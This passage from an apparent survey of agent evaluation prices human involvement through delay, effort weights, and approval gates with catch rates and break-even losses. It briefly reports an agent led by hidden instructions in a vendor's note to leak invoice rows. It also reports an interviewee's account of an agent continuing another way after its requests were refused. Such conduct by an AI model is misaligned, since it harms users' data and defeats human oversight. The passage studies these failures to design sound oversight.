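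The table gives the average cost in the runs, followed by the cost that the mathematical model predicts.

| Availability | Search cost | Coordinated policy | Always Ask | Search Once Then Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 12.6 / 12.9 | 13.4 / 13.4 | 20.1 / 20.7 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 13.4 / 13.4 | 13.4 / 13.4 | 25.3 / 26.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 31.5 / 30.7 | 42.1 / 42.7 | 44.5 / 40.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 40.3 / 37.3 | 46.6 / 42.7 | 45.4 / 45.9 |

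Search Once Then Ask is again the worst rule when the manager is always available, because it delays questions that the manager could have answered at once. Coordination brings little or no benefit in that case. Even an always-available manager gives only one answer per period, so under Always Ask the four tasks finish after 2, 2, 3 and 4 periods. The delays add up to 11 periods, compared with 8 if nobody had to queue, and fees of 0.6 per question bring the total to 13.4.

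Delay costs can be noisy when the manager is scarce. In both rows for a scarce manager, Always Ask and Search Once Then Ask came out of the runs in the opposite order to the model's predictions. The agents made no errors, so the reversal reflects when the manager happened to be available in ten draws. Costs within a setting had standard deviations of about 17 to 25. Even if its agents behave perfectly, a study with random reply times needs far more than ten availability histories per setting, and it should use the same histories for every configuration, as Wang and colleagues did.

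### Sleep, absence and a twenty-minute session

With constant availability, the manager is as likely to answer at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. In the Copilot records, however, Liu and colleagues found that activity rose to four or five times its baseline in the daytime and fell substantially overnight and at weekends. Constant availability also can't match the spread of real gaps. If it is set to match the 1.4-minute median in the coding logs, it gives a mean of about 2 minutes, while the mean in the logs is 39.5 minutes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest modelling people who check in for a session, answer several questions and then leave.

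*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes Proactivity-Gym, a simulator with a schedule of this sort. It has ten scenarios, each covering 7 to 10 simulated days, in which an agent helps a user with work and everyday tasks, often before the user asks. A simulated clock runs throughout, including when the user is asleep or otherwise away. During these absences, the simulator doesn't deliver the agent's messages, and requests for approval get no decision.

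A schedule lets the agent plan when to ask. If the user sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., a question at 10:50 p.m. may get a quick answer, while one at 11:10 p.m. waits almost eight hours. If the user's availability is constant, the agent has no reason to prefer the earlier time.

The user may also have too little time for everything the agent needs to raise. In a shopping scenario, the user has a 20-minute phone session on Tuesday morning. Reviewing a purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing a warranty takes 20, so the session can't fit both. Orders close at noon, but the user can add the warranty within 30 days, so the agent should present the purchase on Tuesday and save the warranty for a session on Sunday. Current agents handle such choices poorly. On a measure of whether they dealt with urgent work first and deferred the rest, Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7 percent, and the other eight models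 all scored below 20 percent, with their reasoning modes turned off.

Proactivity-Gym doesn't penalize delay, but its companion study with 30 people suggests that contacting someone later can sometimes deserve a smaller penalty. Participants accepted correct help that competed with their ongoing tasks in only 26.7 percent of cases, but accepted help prepared while they slept in 97.8 percent, even when it needed correction the next morning. When immediate help took only 10 minutes to review and threatened no deadline, they still preferred to have it later in 64.4 percent of cases. Participants were judging written scenarios about help that nobody had requested, so the percentages may not carry over to clarifying questions. Still, they are evidence against penalizing every hour of delay equally. If nobody needs the result before morning, the overnight delay weight should be zero, and interrupting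 someone in the evening should carry the larger penalty.

### Delay settings to report

A reader can't work out the cost of waiting from the number of questions alone, so the study has to state its assumptions about time. The table lists these assumptions, with invented values for the airline booking.

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Clock | Each agent action takes 10 simulated seconds |
| Reply time | Drawn from recorded gaps between 5 seconds and 8 hours |
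| Schedule | No replies from 23:00 to 07:00 |
| Sharing | One traveller per agent, or one supervisor for ten agents who answers the most urgent question first |
| Work during the wait | The agent may search and do unaffected steps, and may withdraw its question |
| No reply | After 24 hours the agent leaves the booking unchanged |
| Delay charge | 0.02 per hour added to the finish time, with nights free |
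| Agent's knowledge | The prompt gives the schedule but not the reply time |
| Repetition | 200 reply histories, identical for every configuration |

When some waits are very long, the rule for handling a missing reply matters as much as the delay weight. An agent that gives up after a day limits its delay penalty but may lose the task reward. It could still succeed if it waited indefinitely, but the penalty would keep growing.

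The same settings apply when the agent is waiting for an approval, although a refusal can add another round of work and waiting. *The Agent Board* (2026) proposes testing this with a simulated person whose reply times vary and who sometimes rejects the first draft. It also warns that a simulated clock may hide behaviour that appears only with real delays. A small trial with real waits would help check, for example, whether an agent can still resume its task correctly after a night's pause.

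Researchers who keep the instant answer should say so and describe their result as the net score with no penalty for delay. They can still log how many separate times the agent stopped for a reply and what work it could have done meanwhile. If the agent always stops work until the reply arrives and has no access to the clock, readers can then add their own reply times to the recorded runs and try several values. If the agent works, searches or withdraws questions while it waits, the researchers have to rerun the experiment with the delays in place.

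## Weighting each contact by the effort it takes

A delay penalty accounts for the time spent waiting for an answer but not the effort of giving one. The airline agent might ask "economy or business?" in one run and "please put these eight flights in order of preference" in another. Each message contains one request, so a per-request penalty would be the same for both, although ranking eight flights takes much longer than choosing a cabin.

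An *effort-weighted cost* adds up a weight for each contact instead of counting contacts. The simulated human can't supply the weights, so researchers have used four sources: ratings by a language model, people's choices between recorded runs, word counts, and timings of real people.

### Surcharges from a judge model

In the earlier recount, the full measure that Zhang and colleagues used adds two surcharges to the basic charge of one unit per message. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, acts as judge and rates each message's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. The cost of a message is then

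**1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)**

A message with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. The range is from 1 for a perfect message to 3 for the worst possible message.

The readability rating depends on things like whether the user can tell what the agent needs and whether the message avoids jargon and asks for only one thing. A message gets a high value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task depends on it, and the user can supply it. The judge sees the conversation up to the message but not the reply or the outcome, so it can't mark down a sensible question for an answer that turned out not to help.

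In one example, two agents handling the same request each ask one question. One asks the user to confirm their only order, and the other proposes a replacement that only the user can approve. Counting questions would score both agents the same, but the value surcharge penalizes the needless confirmation more heavily.

Two people compared 80 pairs of messages on each scale, and the judge agreed with them 90 percent of the time on both, about as often as they agreed with each other. Grok-4.6, given the same instructions, agreed with them less often, 77 percent of the time on value and about 71 percent on readability. On a larger sample of 1,989 questions, Grok's ratings gave an average reading surcharge of 0.27, compared with 0.16 from the original judge's. The value surcharges were almost equal, so switching judges would raise the average cost of a message by only about 6 percent.

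Zhang and colleagues also found that their judge, itself an OpenAI model, favored the readability of messages from OpenAI models more strongly than people did. They compare policies that run on the same model, so most of this bias cancels. It doesn't cancel in a comparison with an autonomous configuration, which sends no messages to rate, so a lenient judge would directly lower the human effort counted for the gated configuration.

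### Sixty pairs with equal counts

To test whether the surcharges capture anything that people notice, Zhang and colleagues showed two professional annotators 120 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same model had worked on the same task. The number of optional messages differed in 60 pairs and was equal in the other 60. The annotators didn't see the costs, the models' names or the explicit outcomes. They chose which conversation was more tiring overall, and then which had more burdensome questions.

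When two conversations had equal counts, the annotators picked the higher-cost one as more tiring in 75 percent of the answers that expressed a preference (95 percent interval 64.5 to 84.9). Guessing would score 50 percent. The table shows how well each part of the cost predicted the annotators' choices on its own.

| What ranks the two conversations | Agreement on which is more tiring (%) | Agreement on question burden (%) |
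|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| Question value alone | 73.6 | 71.1 |
| Reading effort alone | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| Number of words in the questions | 56.7 | 49.6 |

Nearly all of the agreement comes from question value, but reading effort could still matter, since the study could hardly have detected its effect. Zhang and colleagues included an equal-count pair only if the two costs differed by at least 0.5 units, and that difference came mostly from value. The median gap was 0.70 units for value and 0.10 for reading effort. Excluding pairs with similar costs also favors the full cost in general.

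The column for overall tiredness is the better evidence, because annotators rating question burden were instructed to consider how frequent, readable and justified the questions were, which are the three components of the cost. Some of the agreement on question burden may just mean that they followed the instructions.

The study can't establish how large the surcharges should be. Zhang and colleagues set both weights to 1 before collecting any human judgments, and they describe the result as "a comparison scale, not measured time". When two conversations have the same number of messages, multiplying both surcharges by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. When the numbers differed, the message count alone gave the same order as the full cost. On these 120 pairs, then, surcharges a tenth as large would have agreed with the annotators just as often, although the message that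 costs 1.4 units would cost only 1.04.

To determine how large the weights should be, a study would need to compare fewer, worse questions with more, better ones. With weights of 1, one terrible question (3 units) is worse than two perfect ones (2 units). With weights of 0.1, the terrible question counts as 1.2 units and is clearly better than the two perfect ones. A designer could ask people which option they would rather answer.

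A net score that includes the value surcharge penalizes a needless question twice. The question already lowers the score by adding to the human cost without raising the task reward, and the surcharge lowers it further. This is fair if pointless questions irritate people. The annotators' choices suggest that they do, though the annotators were reading conversations rather than taking part in them. The second penalty makes less sense if the price is meant to cover working time, because confirming an order takes about as long whether or not the agent could have looked it up.

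Zhao and colleagues' robot study, described earlier, assigns the largest penalty to the most informative answers, so the two schemes create opposite incentives. Neither weight measures how hard the person has to work.

The surcharges barely changed the savings from caps in the earlier recount, but they can have a larger effect for one model in one domain. On the telecom tasks with a cap of one, question review reduced Grok-4.6's messages by 17.4 percent but its full cost by only 8.1 percent, so the average cost per message rose.

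### Penalties fitted to people's choices

A designer can estimate the weights from people's choices instead of choosing the weights and then checking them. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that book rides, to find out how much worse an extra message to the user is than an extra tool call. Their benchmark has 58 tasks in Chinese, a simulated user, and 26 tools for jobs such as finding addresses and matching drivers.

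They charge only for effort above a reference level. To set it, human annotators took the agent's place, using the same tools and talking to the same simulated user. The median number of tool calls and messages they needed became the reference level for the task. It averages 7.5 tool calls and 9.1 messages, which Han and colleagues call turns. A successful run then has the cost

**cost = a × extra tool calls + b × extra turns**

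To estimate a and b, they collected 320 judgments about which of two successful runs of the same task was more efficient. They fitted these with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons, in which the chance that people prefer run 1 to run 2 is

**1 ÷ (1 + e^(cost of run 1 − cost of run 2))**

The fit gave a = 0.1235 and b = 0.2448, so an extra turn counts against a run about twice as much as an extra tool call (90 percent interval 1.4 to 3.0 times). The model predicts that people will prefer the shorter of two runs 56 percent of the time when the runs differ only by one turn, and 92 percent of the time when they differ by ten.

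Above the reference levels, a clarifying question that saves three searches lowers the total cost, even if it doesn't raise the chance of success. An experiment that includes only contacts in the cost would miss this saving because it leaves out the agent's own searches.

Han and colleagues then tested the fitted cost on 14 tasks that they hadn't used for the fit. The annotator expressed a preference in 75 of the 80 pairs.

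| Difference between the two runs | Pairs | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More than three extra turns | 41 | 100.0 |
| One to three extra turns | 12 | 58.3 |
| Tool calls only | 22 | 50.0 |
| All pairs | 75 | 78.7 |

The cost predicts preferences very well when one run has many more turns than the other. When the runs differ only in tool calls, it does no better than chance, because people preferred the run with more calls exactly half the time. In all 11 cases where they preferred more calls, the extra calls were mainly useful checks. For example, one agent made 28 calls to plan a sightseeing trip, 18 of them to compare travel times between stops, and the annotator preferred its run to one with 20 calls.

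Presumably, some questions also protect the user's goal while others waste time. A weight per turn can't distinguish them, but a judge model might be able to.

The two-to-one ratio is also less well supported than the overall accuracy suggests. Weighting turns and tool calls equally gets 77.3 percent of the test pairs right, one pair fewer than the two-to-one ratio. Comparing tool calls only when the numbers of turns are equal gets 80.0 percent, one pair more. The choices show that people dislike extra turns, but they provide little evidence for a ratio of two over a ratio of one or ten.

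### A price against effort, not against success

Every pair in RideWay compares two successful runs, so nobody had to choose between a better chance of success and less effort. The data therefore can't determine how much success an extra turn is worth. But the published score appears to include such a price. Han and colleagues give a failed run zero and a successful run

**score = e^(−cost)**

Each extra turn multiplies this score by 0.78, so a turn is worth taking only if it raises the chance of success by 28 percent of its current value, for instance from 50 to 64 percent. That is a large gain to require of one message, and nobody asked the annotators about this penalty.

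In the Bradley–Terry model, b is large when people nearly always prefer the run with fewer turns and small when their choices are erratic. Suppose two groups of annotators dislike extra turns equally, but one group reads carelessly. The careless group would produce smaller values of both a and b, so the score would penalize an extra turn less. A designer who took b as a measure of how much people dislike extra turns would wrongly conclude that the careless group minds them less.

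If both penalties were divided by ten, the score would still put every pair of successful runs of the same task in the same order, but an extra turn would reduce it by 2.4 percent instead of 22 percent. Han and colleagues tried replacing e^(−cost) with 1 ÷ (1 + cost) and found that the ranking of 24 models hardly changed. But a successful run with five extra turns and no extra tool calls keeps 29 percent of its score under their original formula and 45 percent under the alternative.

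These differences matter once the comparison includes failures. On the 14 test tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded 88.1 percent of the time, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Opus scored 0.61 because Opus used more extra effort. The direction of that gap reflects people's preferences about effort, but the scale of the penalties determines its size and therefore how many failures would cancel it.

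A fit like this gives an exchange rate between kinds of effort. A designer could use it to define the human cost, counting an extra turn as 1 and an extra tool call as 0.5, and then multiply the total by a separate price. Zhang and colleagues separate cost from price in this way. They say the price differs between users and is unknown in advance, so they report reward and cost separately, along with the break-even price.

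People's judgments can also set the price itself, provided that success varies in the data. The PARADISE regression could provide such a price because it predicted user satisfaction from both task success and dialogue costs. If a regression like this gave success a weight of 2 and each question a weight of −0.1 (both invented), one question would lower satisfaction as much as a 5-percentage-point drop in success.

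Alternatively, a designer could ask people to choose between two services, one that gets 90 percent of bookings right with five questions and one that gets 80 percent right with one question. For someone who has no preference between them, the four extra questions cancel out a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy, or 2.5 points per question.

The reference level helps show whether an agent wastes more of the user's time than a competent person would. But when a gated agent is compared with an autonomous configuration, the reference level leaves much of the human's work uncounted. For example, if the reference is nine turns and the gated agent uses eight, its human cost is zero whatever price is set.

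Han and colleagues found that raising or lowering every reference level by one or two units hardly affected their accuracy. This is unsurprising because both runs in a pair have the same reference level, which cancels if both exceed it. It wouldn't cancel in a comparison with an autonomous run. With the fitted penalties, lowering the reference level by two turns would cut the score of a long gated run by 39 percent. For this comparison, the designer should drop the reference level and penalize every contact, starting with the first.

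### Word allowances

Counting words is simpler than collecting judgments, and the log already contains them. In their factual-question experiments, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the agent one allowance for the words the user has to read and another for the words the user has to write. The charge on each side is

**words above the allowance ÷ allowance**

With allowances of 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, a 120-word question incurs a penalty of 0.2, and a 60-word answer adds another 0.2. Together, these penalties would take away 40 percent of the maximum reward of 1 for a correct answer. A 90-word question with a 40-word answer would incur no penalty.

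The agent counts this penalty when it decides whether another question is worthwhile. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B when the user couldn't correct a wrong answer.

| Allowance, agent / user (words) | Questions asked | Correctness of the answer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 0.544 |
| 300 / 150 | 5.18 | 0.550 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 0.553 |

Answering without asking any questions scored 0.495. The smallest allowance added about 4 points of correctness with two questions, and quadrupling it added another 1.6 points with 3.6 more questions. A designer who stops at the smallest allowance is therefore acting as if avoiding another question is worth at least 0.4 points of correctness, although the allowance is stated in words and looks like a matter of taste.

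It isn't entirely clear whether the allowance applies to each message or to the whole conversation. The paper's appendix defines it per message, but one of its plots compares it with the total number of words used. With a per-message allowance, an agent can ask twenty 40-word questions without being charged, so the charge only discourages long messages, whereas every question uses up some of a shared allowance. The steep rise in questions in the table suggests the allowance is shared, since few clarifying questions are anywhere near 100 words long. A study that charges by length should state which rule its code applies.

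Word count can also be a poor measure of the user's effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tell their simulated user to answer in one sentence, so a question that would make a real person write a paragraph gets the same short reply as an easy one. The word count then reflects the simulator's instructions more than the difficulty of the question. Length can be misleading even with real people, since a traveller might answer "Economy" immediately or only after asking their employer about the travel policy.

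Measuring length does help account for the effort of reading the final result, which a count of contacts misses. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and television versions. With more than minimal reasoning, answering directly like this scored better than any of the methods that asked questions. The grading didn't penalize length, so an agent could do well by covering several interpretations and leaving the user to find the right one.

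The autonomous configuration avoids asking a question by giving the person more to read. In a comparison that counts only contacts, this strategy adds no human effort. If one configuration produces much longer results than the other, the designer should count reading time for both, even though only one asks questions.

### Response times from real people

Timing people is the most direct way to measure how much work a question takes. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how a program can learn from people which words sound positive and which sound negative. In its simplest question, a person labels one word. In a *selection*, they pick the most positive word from a list and label it. In a *ranking*, they order the whole list and mark where the positive words end.

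They recruited people online and recorded how long the answers took. After attention checks, data remained from 83 people for selections and 63 for rankings. For a list of n words, the fitted times in seconds were

**selection = 4.01 + 0.63n**

**ranking = −0.32 + 4.41n**

Each extra word adds about seven times as much work to a ranking as to a selection. The times varied a lot between answers, so the formulas describe averages.

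Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then ran the learning experiments with simulated people, whose answers came from earlier human ratings of the words. The table shows how many questions the program needed to classify 75 percent of words correctly, using lists of four. The last column multiplies that number by the time each question took.

| Question type | Questions needed | Seconds per answer | Total minutes |
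|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Select from four | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Rank four | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

By count, rankings are far better than selections, because the program needs fewer than half as many. In human time they are about equal. A designer who charged a fixed price per question would choose rankings and gain nothing for the person answering them. (The 4.4 seconds for a label may be an extrapolation, since it matches the average of the two formulas for a list of one word.)

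Small changes in how long each type of question takes to answer can change which type is best. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated how much information each type provides per second. Ranking ten words was best with the measured times, but choosing between two was best with a different set of assumed times, such as another interface might produce. Researchers should therefore check timings from one interface before using them for another.

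These methods suit experiments with simulated humans well, because the simulator supplies the answer and a small study with real people supplies the time it would have taken. To avoid timing every question, the designer could sort questions into a few grades, such as answering yes or no, choosing from a list, ranking a list and writing a free answer. They could then time twenty people on examples of each grade and assign the average time to every question in that grade.

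Laboratory timings leave out the effort of dealing with an interruption, because the participants were already at the screen, answering one question after another. A traveller who gets a message during a meeting has to notice it, remember the booking and find their place again afterward. The designer can represent this effort as a fixed time per message, on top of the time for each answer.

Suppose the airline agent can either send four messages, each asking the traveller to choose between two options, or send one message asking them to rank eight flights. Using the word-task formulas as a rough guide, the four choices take 21 seconds in total and the ranking takes 35, so the four choices are less work if we ignore interruptions. But they interrupt the traveller three more times, so the ranking is better if each interruption adds the equivalent of more than about 4.6 seconds of work. Counting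 only messages would always favor the ranking, while counting only answering time would always favor the four choices.

Measured times also make the earlier conversion into dollars more reliable. At $30 an hour, the 35-second ranking costs about 29 cents, excluding any charge for the interruption.

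## Pricing approvals of actions

When the airline agent asks "may I save this change?", the traveller can answer in a few seconds, and that time can be priced using measured response times. The benefit is harder to score because a "yes" only lets the agent do what it was about to do anyway, whereas the answer to a clarifying question raises the task reward by helping the agent produce a better result.

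### What determines the number of approvals

An agent asks fewer questions as it becomes surer of what the person wants. It doesn't need fewer approvals, because a rule decides which actions require one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a typical rule. Software blocks every action on a list of forbidden ones, lets through every action on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to the human. The number of approvals is therefore

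**number of actions × share of actions that neither list covers**

An agent that splits the same work into more commands may need more approvals. Unlike a price per question, which mostly tests how well the agent chooses its questions, a price per approval mostly tests the designer's rule for when approval is required.

### Why a task-success score rejects every approval

Suppose the human answers only yes or no, the answer gives the agent no new information about the task, and the score measures only whether the agent finished the task. Asking for approval at any positive price can then only lower the net score. If the human says yes, the agent takes the same action and earns the same reward. If the human refuses a harmless action, the reward stays the same or falls. Refusing a harmful action prevents harm, but the score doesn't include that benefit.

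*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. A score that checks only whether the auditor received the totals could give full marks to a run that leaked the rows and penalize a reviewer who stopped the leak.

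HAS-Bench avoids part of this problem by failing any run with an unauthorised protected action. But the penalty is then the whole task reward, whether the agent changed a seat or cancelled a trip.

### A test that includes the harm

The correction is to charge both configurations for the harm they cause. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, q the chance that the human stops a harmful action (the *catch rate*), and L the loss if it goes ahead. Without a gate, the expected loss per action is p × L. With a gate, it is p × (1 − q) × L, plus the cost of the review and the delay. The gate therefore pays when

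**p × q × L > review cost + delay cost**

Suppose a review takes 15 seconds at $1 a minute, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the human catches 90 percent of the harmful ones. Each approval costs $0.25 and prevents 0.0009 harmful actions on average, so the break-even loss per harmful action is $0.25 ÷ 0.0009, or about $278. If each approval also makes the task wait 15 minutes at $0.10 a minute, the cost rises to $1.75 and the break-even loss to about $1,944. Waiting accounts for $1.50 of that $1.75, so answering sooner would reduce the cost much more than reading faster.

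With those figures, requiring approval for booking changes that cost $200 to undo isn't worthwhile, even without counting the wait, but requiring it for $50,000 bank transfers easily is.

The loss can include the user's trust as well as any repairs. In the study by Oh and colleagues, 30 people read simulated week-long logs in which the agent's work was always correct. When the agent stopped following the user's stated preference about when to ask and when to act, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When it followed the preference again, trust rose by only 1.27 points.

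Approvals can also prevent wasted work. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks partway through a task cut completion time by 13.54 percent compared with a single check at the end, because people could correct an error before the agent built on it. If a mistake takes ten minutes to redo and occurs before one check in ten, a check that catches 90 percent of mistakes saves 54 seconds on average. A 15-second check is therefore well worth making even if nothing dangerous can happen, though the saving shrinks as agents make fewer mistakes.

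The test treats each action separately, although an unnoticed error can spoil later actions too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) allows for this by making the expected harm per unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If c is the cost of a review, h is the starting level of expected harm and β is the rate at which errors spread, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is

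**(c − h) ÷ (2βh)**

where that value lies between 0 and 1. In its worked examples, the human should review about a fifth of actions when h is a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when h is 0.8 of it. The simple test would recommend no reviews in either case, because h is below c. Those shares depend on an assumed value of β, but they show that the simple test can undervalue a gate on long tasks.

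### Reviewers who miss harm and refuse harmless actions

A catch rate of 90 percent may be optimistic. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions, half of them on harmful requests. Each participant used one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the command. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the "ledger", reorganised the same facts to state the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps.

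The last two columns assume, as before, that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that review costs $1 a minute. The final column also assumes the same 15-minute wait as before.

| Interface | Median seconds | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Break-even loss | With the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 | 45.0 | 8.3 | $604 | $3,937 |
| Exact details | 23.4 | 56.7 | 10.0 | $688 | $3,335 |
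| Full log | 38.6 | 67.5 | 12.5 | $953 | $3,175 |
| Ledger | 33.2 | 75.8 | 14.2 | $730 | $2,708 |

Without the wait, the short description has the lowest break-even loss, but it is not always the best gate. The ledger costs $0.28 more per approval and stops about 31 more of every 100 harmful requests, so it is the better choice when the loss is above about $914. With the wait, the ledger is best whenever any of these gates is worth its cost, because reading time is then a small part of that cost.

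These catch rates come from a setting where half the requests were harmful. People who see one harmful request in 1,000 would probably read faster and miss a larger share of the harmful ones. The ledger's advantage over the full log is also uncertain, since the interval for the adjusted difference includes zero.

The test should also include wrong refusals, which add (1 − p) × the wrong-refusal rate × the cost of a wrong refusal to the right-hand side. When nearly every request is harmless, this term can exceed the cost of the review time. If each wrong refusal costs $5 (an invented figure), the break-even loss for the short description rises from $604 to about $1,529.

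A refusal prevents harm only if the agent respects it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several requests and then watching the agent continue another way. An experiment should therefore base the catch rate on whether the harm occurred, not on whether the human clicked "deny".

### Every command, a batch or only irreversible actions

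Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 deployed agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval during a task. Many, including Claude Code and Cursor, can ask about each command. They estimate that one request to restructure a login module can trigger dozens of prompts. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks the user to approve its plan and, later, the finished code changes. Codex runs commands inside a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment, and asks only when a command would reach outside it. According to Anthropic, sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent.

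The table shows how the unit changes the bill for a task with 50 commands, each with a one in 1,000 chance of harm. The numbers of approvals, review times and shares of harm are invented, except for the 84 percent reduction for the sandbox. The share of harm is the part of the total expected loss that reaches the reviewer, who catches 90 percent of it.

| What needs approval | Approvals and time each | Review cost | Cost with 15-minute waits | Share of harm at the gate (%) | Break-even loss, without / with waits |
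|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every command | 50 at 15 s | $12.50 | $87.50 | 100 | $278 / $1,944 |
| Batches of ten | 5 at 60 s | $5.00 | $12.50 | 100 | $111 / $278 |
| Leaving the sandbox | 8 at 15 s | $2.00 | $14.00 | 80 | $56 / $389 |
| The whole plan | 1 at 120 s | $2.00 | $3.50 | 30 | $148 / $259 |
| Irreversible actions | 2 at 15 s | $0.50 | $3.50 | 50 | $22 / $156 |

Asking only about irreversible actions has the lowest break-even loss, but it leaves half the expected harm unreviewed. Requiring approval for every command adds 48 approvals and $12, which is worthwhile only if the average loss is above about $533, or $3,733 if waiting time is included. A designer should apply the break-even test to these 48 approvals separately, because the benefit of reviewing the two dangerous commands can make the whole gate look worthwhile even when the extra approvals are not.

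Batching approvals looks attractive when waiting is penalized heavily, since the task stops five times instead of 50, but it works only if the agent can propose ten commands before seeing the result of the first. Approving a plan also keeps the penalty low, but the reviewer can't see problems that arise later, such as the hidden instructions in the vendor's note.

Even when every command requires approval, approvers can miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, sending a file to an approved auditor looks fine by itself. With the ledger, participants still approved 22 of 80 harmful requests of this kind, compared with 7 of 40 where the request itself revealed the problem.

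To choose which actions should require approval, a designer could start from a published scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, largely by how easy they are to reverse. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, contacting a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a payment is irreversible. The paper records data sensitivity separately, because an agent that only reads files can still be risky.

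Many products also offer an "always allow" button, which approves all later actions of the same kind. This reduces the effort of review but also lowers the catch rate for those actions to zero. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used the button simply to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. An experiment should log the later actions as unreviewed, not as approvals that took no effort.

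Some users turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of the 290 reports it analysed to automatic approval, which users accepted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. At 15 seconds each, 300 prompts would take 75 minutes and cost $75 at the price used here.

### A simulated approver with fixed rules

Proactivity-Gym, the multi-day simulator by Oh and colleagues, separates the approval decision from the conversation. The agent submits a message with an explicit list of proposed actions. A *state machine*, a program that follows fixed rules, then approves, declines or defers the request. The decision depends on the actions, the simulated time, the user's persona, earlier decisions and the current trust level.

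The program never permits an action it doesn't recognise. If several actions need approval together and the agent lists only some of them, the program permits none of the ones listed. A language model then puts the decision into words. The software checks the agent's later actions against the recorded decision, so a reply worded too generously can't grant extra permission.

Each persona has its own rule for which actions need approval. In a shopping scenario, the agent can save a purchase plan and then spend £160 on a monitor and cable. The "Reviewer" persona requires approval for both steps, the "Planner" only for the purchase, and the "Operator" for neither. All three require approval before the agent submits a claim for a replacement or a refund.

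Fixed rules make approval decisions repeatable, which helps when comparing configurations. Results could differ considerably if a language model made the decisions instead. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a model approver agreed with a rule-based one on only 61 percent of 521 requests. Fixed rules also catch every harmful action they cover, whereas a real reviewer may skim a prompt and miss one. To represent such a reviewer, the designer could have the program approve some harmful requests at random, at a rate taken from a study with people.

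Oh and colleagues set no penalty for each approval request. They score the quality of the work separately from whether the agent's choice to ask, suggest or act matched the user's preference. An agent that needlessly asks the Operator for permission loses credit on the second measure, but another needless request in the same task carries no separate penalty.

### Turan's charge for needless reviews

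Few experiments with simulated humans charge for approvals. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that company policy requires from their charges. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks with a simulated user, reports time and cost only for the agent's model. *READY or Not* (2026) reports the share of cases that an agent must send to a human to reach a required level of reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 percent raises that share by an average of 23 percentage points, which can increase the total cost of review.

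*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) is an exception. It simulates a guard program that either allows an agent's action or sends it to a reviewer. The penalty is 1 unit for sending a safe action to the reviewer, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that the guard should have blocked. For one of the two models tested, sending every action to the reviewer gave the lowest total penalty.

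That result depends heavily on the charges, as Turan acknowledges, and on the mix of actions. Of the 125 actions, 83 are dangerous, and the average charge for allowing a dangerous action is about 22 units. If the charge for each review were 1 unit and the reviewer caught everything, reviewing all actions would beat reviewing none only when more than about one action in 22 was dangerous. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, the expected loss without review would be about 0.02 units per action, far less than the charge for a review.

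Turan also assigns no penalty for reviewing an action that does need approval. This is reasonable for judging the guard's mistakes, but it leaves out much of the reviewer's work.

In a separate simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for a set number of reviews, then the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points per review to a floor of 20 percent. When fatigue began after 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of dangerous actions through, while sending only 64 percent of actions let 42 percent through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to people, so the exact optimum means little, but the simulation shows how much fatigue could matter. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a 25-cent review breaks even at a loss of $250 per harmful action when the reviewer is fresh, and at $1,250 once the catch rate has fallen to 20 percent.

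### Measurements that supply the missing numbers

Hsu and colleagues list the evidence a financial institution should collect to show that its approvals are genuine: how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, whether the screen shows the affected resource and the consequence, and the quality of a sample of reviews. If the institution finds from its logs that people accept proposals reflexively, it must classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The equivalent in an experiment is a gated configuration with a catch rate near zero.

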